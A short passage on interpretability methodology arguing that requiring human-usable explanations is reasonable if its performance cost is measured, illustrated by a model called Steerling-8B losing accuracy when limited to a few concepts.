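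Researchers can reasonably require that people be able to use an explanation, if they state this as part of its purpose and measure how much the requirement reduces performance. Steerling-8B, for example, predicted less well when researchers limited it to a few concepts. An engineer might accept that loss to get an explanation she can read, but she would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use the concepts left out.
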